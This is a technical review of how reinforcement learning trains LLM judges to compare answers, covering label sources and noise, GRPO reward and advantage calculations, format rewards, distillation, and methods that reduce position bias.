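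Neither *Self-Taught Evaluators* nor the papers on EvalPlanner and J1 report how often people agree with the labels. The closest measurement, in *PADMÉ*, is for a different kind of synthetic pair. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) told customer-service agents to behave well, acceptably or badly on one criterion, such as friendliness, and labelled each pair of conversations according to those instructions. Three people then compared each of 150 pairs, and their majority agreed with the label on 73.3% of them. Two small language models then vetoed every pair whose label they disagreed with, and agreement rose to 84.6% among the remaining 104 pairs. Only 14 of the 36 pairs that the first model rejected had labels that matched the human majority, so this sort of filter does find bad labels.

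Altered-instruction labels may well be more accurate than that, because an answer about the wrong subject should be easier to recognise than service that is acceptable rather than good. This is a guess, and the accuracy depends on how much the model changes the instruction.

The errors are also likely to fall among the harder pairs, which are the ones training needs. In *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating test conversations, the researchers checked 120 synthetic pairs by hand and found few bad labels overall, but the bad and ambiguous ones were concentrated among the pairs that judges found hardest. Reinforcement learning needs pairs that the judge sometimes gets wrong, so selecting for difficulty can also select for bad labels. This problem is worse without an answer key, because close similarity between the two answers is then itself a reason to doubt the label.

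It is unclear how much label error a trained judge can tolerate. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses language models in place of human annotators, gives a rough indication for reward models. The researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. When its training labels had no added noise, quality kept improving as the number of answers grew. When they flipped 25% of the labels at random, the reward model showed overoptimization, meaning that selecting harder for a high score eventually stopped improving the answers. No lower noise level they tried had this effect, and 25% is close to the 27% error rate that Chang and colleagues found before filtering. Random flips are a mild kind of error, though, because they contain no pattern for a judge to learn, while mistakes with a common cause can train it to make the same errors consistently.

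### Other sources of labels

Developers can label open-ended pairs in several other ways. Each makes different skills learnable and has its own bias.

| Source of the label | What a judge can learn | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Altered instruction | Whether an answer addresses the request | Favouring answers that echo the prompt |
| Stronger model against weaker | General competence | The stronger model's style and length |
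| Deliberate damage | Finding particular faults | Neglect of faults nobody thought to insert |
| A stronger judge | Any quality the stronger judge can recognise | The stronger judge's own mistakes |
| Human choices | What people prefer, including taste | The annotators' habits and the rating scheme |

**A stronger model against a weaker one.** The developer has a large and a small model answer the same prompt, and labels the large model's answer as better. This takes little effort and works for any prompt, including a request for a poem. But the large model's answer is better only on average, so some labels are wrong. A capable judge also learns almost nothing from pairs with a large gap in quality. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 97.6% on RewardBench's Chat section, which contains many such pairs, before Wang and colleagues trained it. The judge can also pick the preferred answer by recognising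 the stronger model's polish.

Park and colleagues reversed this arrangement. In their altered-instruction pairs, the chosen answer came from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset, and the more capable GPT-4 wrote the off-topic answer. The more polished answer was therefore usually the wrong one, which should counteract a judge's existing bias toward polish. On its own, such data might teach a judge to penalize good writing, but Park and colleagues added only 8,504 synthetic pairs, about a third of them built this way, to 268,000 existing preference examples. The resulting judge outperformed one trained without the synthetic pairs in every category of the three benchmarks they used, though one of these, LLMBar, includes pairs made by nearly the same method.

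**Deliberate damage.** The other two-thirds of Park and colleagues' pairs have a rejected answer with a planted fault, such as a false fact, a missing part or an irrelevant addition. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote these answers, and GPT-4 then checked that they were wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a more targeted version for questions about images, where language models edit errors into good answers and the edited copies become the rejected ones. Most of the text should stay the same, so the judge has to find the error. This is good practice in careful reading, but it covers only faults that a model can insert on request, and making an essay slightly less insightful is much harder than changing a date. The judge also gets no practice at choosing between two sound answers.

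**Annotation by a stronger judge.** A capable model can compare any two answers, taking tone and insight into account. A judge trained on such a model's labels, like those in UltraFeedback, learns the annotator's mistakes along with its standards. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4 and several other judges and identified six biases. For example, the judges tended to prefer longer answers and answers with specific details such as figures and citations, even when these were wrong. They also favoured answers that invented the contents of a missing document over answers that asked for it. In one of Park and colleagues' own judges, length began to matter noticeably when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.

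More recent models still judge some qualities more reliably than others. Chang and colleagues had 25 models score their conversations. Claude Opus 5, the most accurate overall, agreed with 96% of the labels for friendliness but only 73% for clarity. Some of that disagreement must come from errors in the labels, and tied scores counted as mistakes. Even so, a developer who used one strong judge to label every quality would probably get much better labels for some than for others.

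Xu, Chen and colleagues included pairs from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's collection of human preferences, to teach TIR-Judge about general helpfulness. Only human choices directly record what people like, but people often disagree. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% between annotators in two earlier datasets. They reached 94% on LLMBar by removing or rewriting pairs that had no objectively better answer. One pair they removed came from a prompt asking for any yes-or-no question. The existing label marked "Did you have lunch today?" as better than "Did you attend the meeting?", which can't teach a judge anything general.

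Human labels also reflect decisions by the people who design the rating scheme. Annotators for HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, rated five qualities of each response. To turn these ratings into preferences, Wang and colleagues used a recommended formula that weights correctness at 0.8, helpfulness at 0.65, complexity at 0.55, coherence at 0.45 and verbosity at −0.4. A judge trained on these preferences learns to mark down wordy answers partly because the formula gives verbosity a negative weight.

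Wang and colleagues compared these human labels with their synthetic ones by training the same Llama model on each. On RewardBench, the human labels led after one round, by 85.6% to 83.9%, but the synthetic labels led after the final rounds, by 88.3% to 87.0%. The judge trained on human labels was better in Reasoning (85.1% against 81.0%), and the one trained on synthetic labels was better in Chat-Hard (84.2% against 77.2%). The best mixtures of the two, trained for a single round, scored 85.8%, barely above human labels alone. Since RewardBench tests relevance and correctness far more than taste, these scores can't show which kind of label better teaches a judge to recognise good writing.

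## Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning uses the label on a pair in the same way regardless of how a researcher obtained it. The judge evaluates the pair several times, and training favours the evaluations whose verdicts match the label. Most of the judges discussed here are trained with GRPO. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward, while GRPO estimates it from the rewards the group of outputs receives.

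### One training step

In the earlier invented problem about multiples of 3 and 5, answer A ends in 46, answer B ends in 40, and the label is "B". The judge receives the problem, both answers and an instruction to reason before choosing. It then writes a group of outputs, each with a chain of reasoning and a verdict. J1 uses groups of five, TIR-Judge groups of eight and J4R groups of 32.

Suppose three of five outputs choose B and two choose A. The program gives each correct verdict a reward of 1 and each wrong verdict 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the output did compared with its group. Xu, Zhou and colleagues give the formula

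$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. In the example the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct output therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or about +0.82, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.6)/0.49, or about −1.22. Training makes the three correct outputs more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

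Rarer results get larger advantages, whether positive or negative. If only one of the five outputs had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.0, and each wrong output's would have been −0.5.

When all five verdicts are right, or all five are wrong, every numerator is zero, so the judge learns nothing from a unanimous group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A judge that is right 90% of the time on some pair produces a unanimous group of five 59% of the time, but a unanimous group of 32 only 3% of the time. Large groups waste fewer pairs but take longer to generate. Xu, Zhou and colleagues used a version of GRPO that they designed to counter position bias, and measured 40.9% accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench with groups of 16, 45.0% with 32 and 44.7% with 64.

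A judge that guesses is right half the time, so some worthless reasoning will earn an advantage of +0.82. Over many pairs, though, guessing earns less on average than working through the problem. If half of a judge's outputs work through the problem and reach the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other half guess, the mean reward is 0.7. In a large group, the reasoned outputs then have an average advantage of about +0.44, and the guesses about −0.44. Training gradually replaces guessing with working through the problem, even though the reward doesn't score the reasoning.

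The advantages then enter the objective, the quantity that training tries to increase:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big\{r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big\} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\Bigg]$$

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

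$\theta$ stands for the judge's adjustable parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training pairs and sampled outputs, and $G$ is the group size. The input $q$ contains the prompt and both answers. Output $o_i$ is a sequence of $T_i$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current judge $\pi_\theta$ gives to that token, divided by the probability given by $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$, the version of the judge that wrote the output. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the judge trains.

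The "clip" function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and J4R sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If a token in a correct output had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 does not improve the objective further until the judge writes new outputs, and if the output was wrong, the same is true of lowering it below 0.40. Taking the minimum makes the limit apply in only one direction, so if an update accidentally makes a good token less likely, the next update can still restore it.

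The last term subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the judge as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. J4R sets $\beta$ to 0.0001. J1 sets it to 0.01 for its 8-billion-parameter judge and to 0 for its 70-billion-parameter judge, to encourage more exploration.

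Every token in an output gets the same advantage, because the verdict alone doesn't reveal which sentences of the reasoning made it right or wrong. GRPO also divides by the output's length, so a token in a long wrong evaluation gets a weaker correction than one in a short wrong evaluation. TIR-Judge uses a variant called DAPO, which weights all tokens in a group equally and lets a token's probability rise by up to 30% instead of 20%.

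### Penalties, formats and tools

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The advantage formula produces the same advantages from these rewards as from 1 and 0. In the example, the mean becomes 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.98, which again gives advantages of +0.82 and −1.22.

Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless report different results when they add a negative reward to the 8-billion-parameter J1. They also tested rewarding correct formatting, removing the KL penalty, and adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the judge for keeping its word choices varied. The table gives the default judge's accuracy and how many points each change added or subtracted.

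| Version of J1 (8B) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Negative reward for wrong verdicts | −0.3 | −2.6 | +2.9 | −6.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Format reward | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| No KL penalty | −0.8 | −3.6 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Entropy bonus | −1.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −5.9 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

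Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that rewarding only correct verdicts works best. But the negative reward should have had no effect unless their implementation departed from the formula or treated outputs without a readable verdict separately. If it had none, the differences in that row, 2.9 points on JudgeBench (10 of 350 pairs) and 6.3 on FollowBenchEval (13 of 205), show how much two equivalent training runs can vary. Few other effects in the table are clearly larger than these differences.

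The evidence of a real effect is strongest for the entropy bonus, which lowered all six scores. Whitehouse and colleagues also saw it make the judge's output longer and more repetitive. But the negative reward lowered five of the six scores too, so the default run may have been lucky, which would exaggerate the entropy bonus's effect.

Format rewards have a similar weakness. J4R adds 0.5 to the reward if the output follows the required layout and subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't. Once every output in a group has the right layout, they all get the same 0.5, which cancels out, so a format reward can only matter while the judge still makes formatting mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues found that adding a format reward made no significant difference, which they attribute to their judge having already learned the layout by imitating examples.

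*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite. Removing its format penalty cut RewardBench accuracy from 90.5% to 79.4% for a judge based on Qwen2.5-32B, and from 84.1% to 80.3% for one based on Llama-3-8B. These judges had also been trained to imitate well-formatted examples first, so *RM-R1*'s explanation doesn't account for the difference. Without the penalty, they may have started producing readable verdicts with little reasoning before them.

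TIR-Judge multiplies its terms where J4R adds them. Under J4R's sum, a wrong verdict in the right layout still earns 0.5. Xu, Chen and colleagues instead use

$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_f = 1 \text{ and } R_t = 1]\big).$$

The correctness term $R_c$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The format term $R_f$ is 1 if the output follows the layout and, for prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge runs no code. The tool term $R_t$ is 1 if the judge's code runs without errors and the judge makes at most three calls. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when $R_f$ and $R_t$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0, a correct one with a fault in its format or code use earns 0.1, and a correct one without such a fault earns 1.

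Training can discourage a correct verdict with a coding error even though it earns a reward of 0.1. Suppose a group of five contains two faultless outputs, one correct verdict with a coding error, and two wrong verdicts. The mean reward is 0.42, and the advantages are about +1.22 for the faultless outputs, −0.67 for the correct verdict with the coding error, and −0.88 for the wrong verdicts. Training therefore pushes the judge away from that correct verdict almost as strongly as from the wrong ones.

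Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut syntax errors in its code from 4.95% to 1.20% and formatting errors from 0.97% to 0.17%. Formatting errors were so rare before training that learning the format can't explain much of the judge's improvement on PPE Correctness, from 65.7% to 75.7%.

### Rewarding scores as well as verdicts

A correct verdict shows only which answer is better, so a judge gets the same reward whether it considers that answer slightly better or much better. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to score both answers from 1 to 10, and the reward compares these scores with GPT-4's scores for the same answers. The labels therefore come from a stronger judge, not from an answer key or an altered instruction.

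The reward has four parts. A well-formed output earns 1 point, and formatting errors subtract up to 1. Ranking the answers in the same order as GPT-4 earns 2 points, and any other ranking loses 1.5. If both scores match GPT-4's exactly, the judge earns another point. It earns 0.6 instead if the ranking matches and the scores differ from GPT-4's by no more than 2 in total. The judge earns a further 0.2 if the ranking matches and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

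If GPT-4 scored the two answers 8 and 5, a judge that gives the same scores gets a reward of 4.2. Scores of 9 and 5 get 3.8, while 7 and 5 get 3.6, although both pairs are equally close to GPT-4's scores. So the last part of the reward favours exaggerating a difference over understating it. Reversing the scores to 5 and 8 gets −0.5.

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the extra parts of the reward on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 human-labelled comparisons. Without the rewards for closeness and for a wide gap, the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the labels fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. They removed both at once, so it's unclear which one helped. They also tried a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, which left agreement unchanged but lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.1 to 71.3.

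Huang and colleagues borrowed the idea for Think-J, but when they tied the reward to the gap between the judge's two scores, RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.3% with Llama-3-8B and from 85.3% to 82.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. Judges also tended to push their scores to the extremes. This is compatible with JudgeLRM's result because JudgeLRM's reward also uses GPT-4's scores, whereas the gap between a judge's own scores gives no information about the answers without something to compare it with.

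Whitehouse and colleagues also had J1 produce scores, but rewarded it only for scoring the better answer higher. This version did about as well as the one that gives a verdict, with 59.7% against 59.2% on PPE Correctness and 41.7% against 42.0% on JudgeBench. Scores are still useful for ranking more than two answers.

### Other training methods on the same data

Two older methods can also train a judge on labelled pairs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to reproduce given text, such as a stronger model's evaluation or just the correct verdict. DPO uses two evaluations of the same pair, one that reached the right verdict and one that didn't, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. DPO usually trains on a stored collection of evaluations, so the judge keeps training on old mistakes as it changes, whereas GRPO has the judge write new evaluations throughout training.

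Saha and colleagues trained EvalPlanner with two rounds of DPO on the same training pairs as J1, so the two judges can be compared fairly directly. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 69.6% on PPE overall and EvalPlanner scored 67.9%. J1 also scored higher on JudgeBench (60.0% versus 56.6%) but slightly lower on RewardBench (93.3% versus 93.8%).

The gap is wider for the smaller judges. The 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 59.8% on PPE. EvalPlanner scored 54.1%, lower than the Llama model's 55.5% before any judge training. EvalPlanner improved that model's RewardBench score from 69.5% to 83.0%, so DPO taught it something that didn't raise its PPE score. The instruction to write a plan first probably doesn't explain its lower PPE score, because when Whitehouse and colleagues gave J1 a similar instruction, its scores changed only a little, some up and some down.

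Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared all three methods on J4R's training pairs. They started with CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge that scored 49.1% on JudgeBench with their prompt. For fine-tuning and DPO, they had Llama-3.1-70B write 20 evaluations of each pair and sorted these by whether the verdict was correct.

| Training method | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.7 |
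| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.9 | 33.0 |
| DPO | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.0 | 41.3 |

Imitating a model ten times its size made the judge worse. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that Llama's evaluations are too unlike what CompassJudger would write itself, and that a judge can't surpass a mediocre teacher by copying it. Both explanations are plausible, but they limit what we can conclude from the test about DPO, which would normally use the judge's own evaluations, as EvalPlanner did. The test changed both the algorithm and the source of the evaluations, and GRPO also had the advantage of 32 new outputs per pair.

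Fine-tuning on verdicts without reasoning is a surprisingly strong alternative. In *RM-R1*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 90.9% on RewardBench, against 91.4% for the full recipe. The gap was wider on RMB, a test set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the model scored 65.9%, against 73.0% for the full recipe.

JudgeLRM's results also suggest that reinforcement learning helps most on data unlike the training data. On test pairs labelled by GPT-4, as the training pairs were, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with 83.7% of the labels, and a fine-tuned version of the same model agreed with 82.0%. On PandaLM's human labels, the figures were 78.3% and 73.6%, so the lead grew from 1.7 points to 4.7. PandaLM changes the data and the labeller but does not test a move from mathematics to essays, so this result is only weak evidence about transfer to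 open-ended tasks.

Huang and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO outperformed PPO on RewardBench, scoring 84.1% to PPO's 73.2% with Llama-3-8B and 85.3% to 79.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. The PPO scores for Qwen are doubtful because they match the paper's supervised fine-tuning scores in every category, which may be a copying error. Several other rows in the paper's tables repeat under different labels, so the smaller differences it reports deserve little weight.

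### Whether to imitate a stronger model first

Some researchers train the judge to imitate a stronger model's evaluations before reinforcement learning starts, which makes it harder to tell whether skill learned through reinforcement learning transfers. If a judge has learned to imitate Claude's evaluations of everyday conversations, any later skill at judging conversation may come from that imitation rather than from reinforcement learning on mathematics pairs. Judges that skip this stage, such as J1, give clearer evidence about transfer.

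Chen, Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. They generated about 8,700 evaluations with stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained Qwen models to reproduce them, and then applied GRPO. Huang and colleagues used only 707 examples, written by DeepSeek-R1 for pairs they had selected for difficulty, variety and reliable labels. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of TIR-Judge. TIR-Judge-Distill first learns to imitate about 10,000 correct evaluations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while TIR-Judge-Zero is trained without a teacher.

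| Judge | Starting model | Test set | No teacher | Imitation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Think-J, short explanations | Llama-3-8B | RewardBench | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Think-J, full reasoning | Llama-3-8B | RewardBench | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| TIR-Judge | Qwen3-4B | PPE Correctness | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| TIR-Judge | Qwen3-8B | PPE Correctness | 75.7 | 73.0 |

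Imitation added only 0.6 points to RM-R1's accuracy. Plain GRPO raised the Qwen model from 85.8% to 89.5%, and better instructions raised it to 90.8%. The instructions told the judge to classify each prompt as reasoning or chat, then solve the problem itself if it was reasoning or write grading criteria if it was chat. Reinforcement learning with these instructions had lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Chat section from 95.8% to 92.3%. Imitation brought it back to 95.3%, but accuracy on Reasoning fell from 96.3% to 95.2%.

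A better argument for imitation may be that it makes training more stable. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model without imitation, the reward climbed and then dropped sharply near the end of training. With imitation, it rose smoothly. But J1's rewards rose steadily without a teacher, so training without imitation doesn't always lead to a collapse.

Think-J's results depend on which part of the teacher's text the judge copies. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, writes a long chain of reasoning followed by a short explanation that summarizes it. Copying only the explanation improved the judge, but copying the whole text made it perform worse than it did with no teacher. Huang and colleagues suspect that most comparisons depend on one key factor and that long deliberation therefore adds little.

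TIR-Judge-Zero is trained to imitate its own correct evaluations. After an initial round of reinforcement learning, the judge evaluates each training example four times. Xu, Chen and colleagues keep a correct evaluation whose code runs without errors, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They fine-tune the original Qwen model on these evaluations, apply reinforcement learning again, and repeat the cycle. The extra rounds may explain some of Zero's lead over Distill, which apparently went through reinforcement learning only once. But Distill did better on IFBench, which tests judgement of instruction-following, scoring 74.3% to Zero's 68.9% at 8 billion parameters.

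A teacher probably matters less when the starting model can already reason at length. Chen, Li and colleagues also applied GRPO directly to Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples, including R1's reasoning, without first training them to imitate judges. At 32 billion parameters, these models averaged 81.5% over three test sets, against 81.2% for ordinary Qwen models that had imitated the 8,700 evaluations. At all three sizes, the DeepSeek-trained models did better on RM-Bench, which has a lot of mathematics and code (83.9% against 79.1% at the largest size), and worse on RMB (69.8% against 73.0%).

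## Making verdicts independent of answer order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Training on pairs in random order may not remove it, because such training doesn't directly encourage the judge to pick the same answer when the order changes. J4R and J1 both change the training to encourage this consistency directly, and J1 also has a version that avoids position bias by scoring each answer alone.

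### Position bias on hard pairs

The usual measure of whether verdicts depend on answer order is consistency, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same answer in both orders, right or wrong. Xu, Zhou and colleagues plotted consistency for 11 judges on four test sets. The judges, including those trained with reinforcement learning, were much less consistent on JudgeBench, which has much harder pairs, than on the other three sets, which cover helpfulness and safety, long answers to open questions, and summaries. Xu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that judges are often guessing on hard pairs.

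A judge that guesses at random in each order picks the same answer both times on half of pairs, and some models are close to that rate. On ReasoningJudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B was consistent on 48.9% of pairs and GPT-4.1-nano on 50.5%, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's o1.

But a judge can also be inconsistent because it favours one position. A judge that is guessing should pick the answer shown first in both orders about as often as the answer shown second in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted both patterns for three models comparing news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, choosing the second position both times on 794 of them and the first both times on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs, with 68 favouring the second position and 38 the first, which is closer to the even split expected from guessing.

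A mild preference for the second position can also explain why a judge's verdicts are less consistent on harder comparisons. An obvious difference in quality outweighs the preference, but the preference decides the verdict when the judge can't tell the answers apart. This fits the finding, cited by Pan and colleagues, that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

Testing a judge in only one answer order can hide its dependence on that order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, on the IFEval pairs from PPE. RRM-7B scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, for an average of 52.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

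### Pooling the two orders

Ordinary GRPO doesn't teach a judge that always answers "A" to stop. If it samples four outputs for each ordering of the answers, all four earn a reward of 1 when the better answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, and neither group has any.

Unanimous groups are common. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained on 262,834 examples, with each pair shown in both orders. In 78% of its groups, all the outputs gave the same verdict. Many of those verdicts were presumably confident and correct. So that the judge could still learn from these groups, the developers also rewarded scores close to reference scores, which preference pairs do not include.

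J4R's algorithm, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders as versions of the same problem and compares all their outputs as one group. The pooled rewards in the example are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four correct verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the four wrong ones get −1. Training now discourages the judge from answering "A" when the better answer is second.

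The full advantage has two terms:

$$\hat{A}_{i,\ell} = \frac{R_{i,\ell} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} + \frac{R_{i,\ell} - \bar{R}_{\ell}}{\sigma_{R_\ell}}$$

Here $R_{i,\ell}$ is the reward of output $i$ in order $\ell$. The first term ("global") uses the mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of all the rewards for the pair. The second term ("local") uses only the rewards from the same order, as ordinary GRPO does. J4R samples 16 outputs in each order.

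The global term isn't much use alone. In the example it discourages four outputs equally, so the judge gets no sign of what a better evaluation looks like. The judge has to get the hard order right occasionally, and training has to reinforce those successes strongly. Suppose it is right four times out of four when the better answer comes first, and once out of four when it comes second. The global term gives all five correct verdicts the same +0.77. The local term adds 1.73 to the single success in the hard order, for a total of about +2.51, and adds nothing to the other four, which stay at about +0.77.

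When Xu, Zhou and colleagues removed the local term, JudgeBench accuracy was 49.1%, the same as before training, and they give a similar explanation for this. The table compares this run with the full algorithm and with ordinary GRPO on balanced labels or duplicated pairs (each pair included in both orders). The first column is position-consistent accuracy, and the others can be calculated from it and the consistency figures.

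| Training of CompassJudger-7B | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict flips | Average accuracy over the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 19.7 | 31.1 | 64.7 |
| GRPO, balanced labels | 52.0 | 21.4 | 26.6 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, duplicated pairs, 16 outputs per order | 51.1 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 63.1 |
| GRPO, duplicated pairs, 32 outputs per order | 51.7 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 62.9 |
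| Global term only | 49.1 | 20.3 | 30.6 | 64.4 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 66.3 |

EIS-GRPO beats balanced labels by 4.9 points, or 17 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. The closest comparison is the run with duplicated pairs and 16 outputs per order, because it used the same number of outputs and updates as EIS-GRPO and lacked only the global term. That run scored 5.7 points lower on JudgeBench and 6.2 points lower on the larger ReasoningJudgeBench (38.8% against 45.0%). The global term therefore seems to help when used with the local term.

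The size of the benefit is less certain. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues varied the group size, accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was 4.4 points lower with 24 outputs than with 32. Eight extra outputs probably don't explain a gap that large, so some of it may be due to chance variation between runs.

The last column matters more for the question of transfer. EIS-GRPO raised position-consistent accuracy by 7.7 points, but average accuracy over the two orders by only 1.6. The share of pairs on which the judge flipped its verdict fell by 12 points, but over a third of that reduction came from pairs it now gets wrong in both orders. On ReasoningJudgeBench, average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%, so the trained judge is still not far above chance if it sees each pair once.

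Averaging accuracy over the two answer orders also changes how J4R compares with a larger judge. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 that started from DeepSeek's reasoning model judges 46.4% of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, against J4R's 45.0%, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues reasonably stress how small J4R is. But RM-R1 changes its verdict on about a third of the pairs when the answers are swapped, and its average over the two orders is 63.2%, more than eight points above J4R's. RM-R1 therefore picks the better answer more often, although its verdicts depend more on answer order than J4R's do.

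Consistent verdicts are useful, but ignoring answer order is the same skill whether the judge is comparing essays or equations. If training on mathematics raises a judge's position-consistent accuracy on another kind of task, the judge may have learned only to ignore the order. Average accuracy is better evidence that it has learned to recognise good answers.

### Requiring both verdicts to be right

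J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues, addresses answer order more directly. It puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch and adds a consistency reward that the judge earns only if it picks the better answer in both. This helps a judge that sometimes gets both orders right to do so more often, but not one that always answers "A", because that judge never earns the reward and the verdicts within each of its groups are all the same.

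The table shows the effect on the 8-billion-parameter judge.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | PPE Correctness, average over orders | PPE Correctness, right in both | PPE Correctness, flips | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
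| Consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

Showing the judge both orders during training did not change its flip rate on PPE Correctness. The judge treated the two versions as unrelated examples, the weakness of duplicated data that Xu, Zhou and colleagues set out to fix. The consistency reward cut the flip rate from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised position-consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9%. Average accuracy fell by half a point, so the judge, as with J4R, became more consistent but no better at telling which answer is right.

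The JudgeBench results are less clear. Showing both orders seems to have helped, and the consistency reward added another 3.4 points, but that gain amounts to only 12 pairs. The main published scores for the 8-billion-parameter J1 match the row without the consistency reward, so they apparently don't include its benefit.

Generating a full evaluation in each order takes a lot of computation. *MJ1* (2026) describes a method that needs less, for a judge of answers about images. The judge writes 32 outputs for one order. The training program copies each output, swaps the answers and every reference to them, and deletes the final evaluation and scores. The judge then rewrites only the deleted part. This method can detect position bias only in the final evaluation and scores, since the judge's earlier observations come from the original order.

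### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't favour an answer because of its position. Training labels for such a judge are hard to find, because a preference pair shows which answer is better but not what score either deserves.

Whitehouse and colleagues keep answer order from affecting the verdict by having the pointwise version of J1 score each answer separately. Given the prompt and one answer, the model reasons about the answer and then scores it from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed. The outputs for the two answers both earn a reward of 1 if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.

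The reward is a noisy measure of whether each score is reasonable. If the judge gives the chosen answer a reasonable 7 but the rejected one an unreasonable 8, training penalises both scores. Over many samples this should average out, because a reasonable score will more often lead to the correct ranking. Each pair compares answers to the same prompt, so nothing in training makes a 7 for one prompt mean the same as a 7 for another.

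*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) cites PaTaRM, another judge trained with GRPO to turn pairwise labels into pointwise scores. Pairwise labels are easier to collect than pointwise ones, which require people to agree on what deserves an 8.

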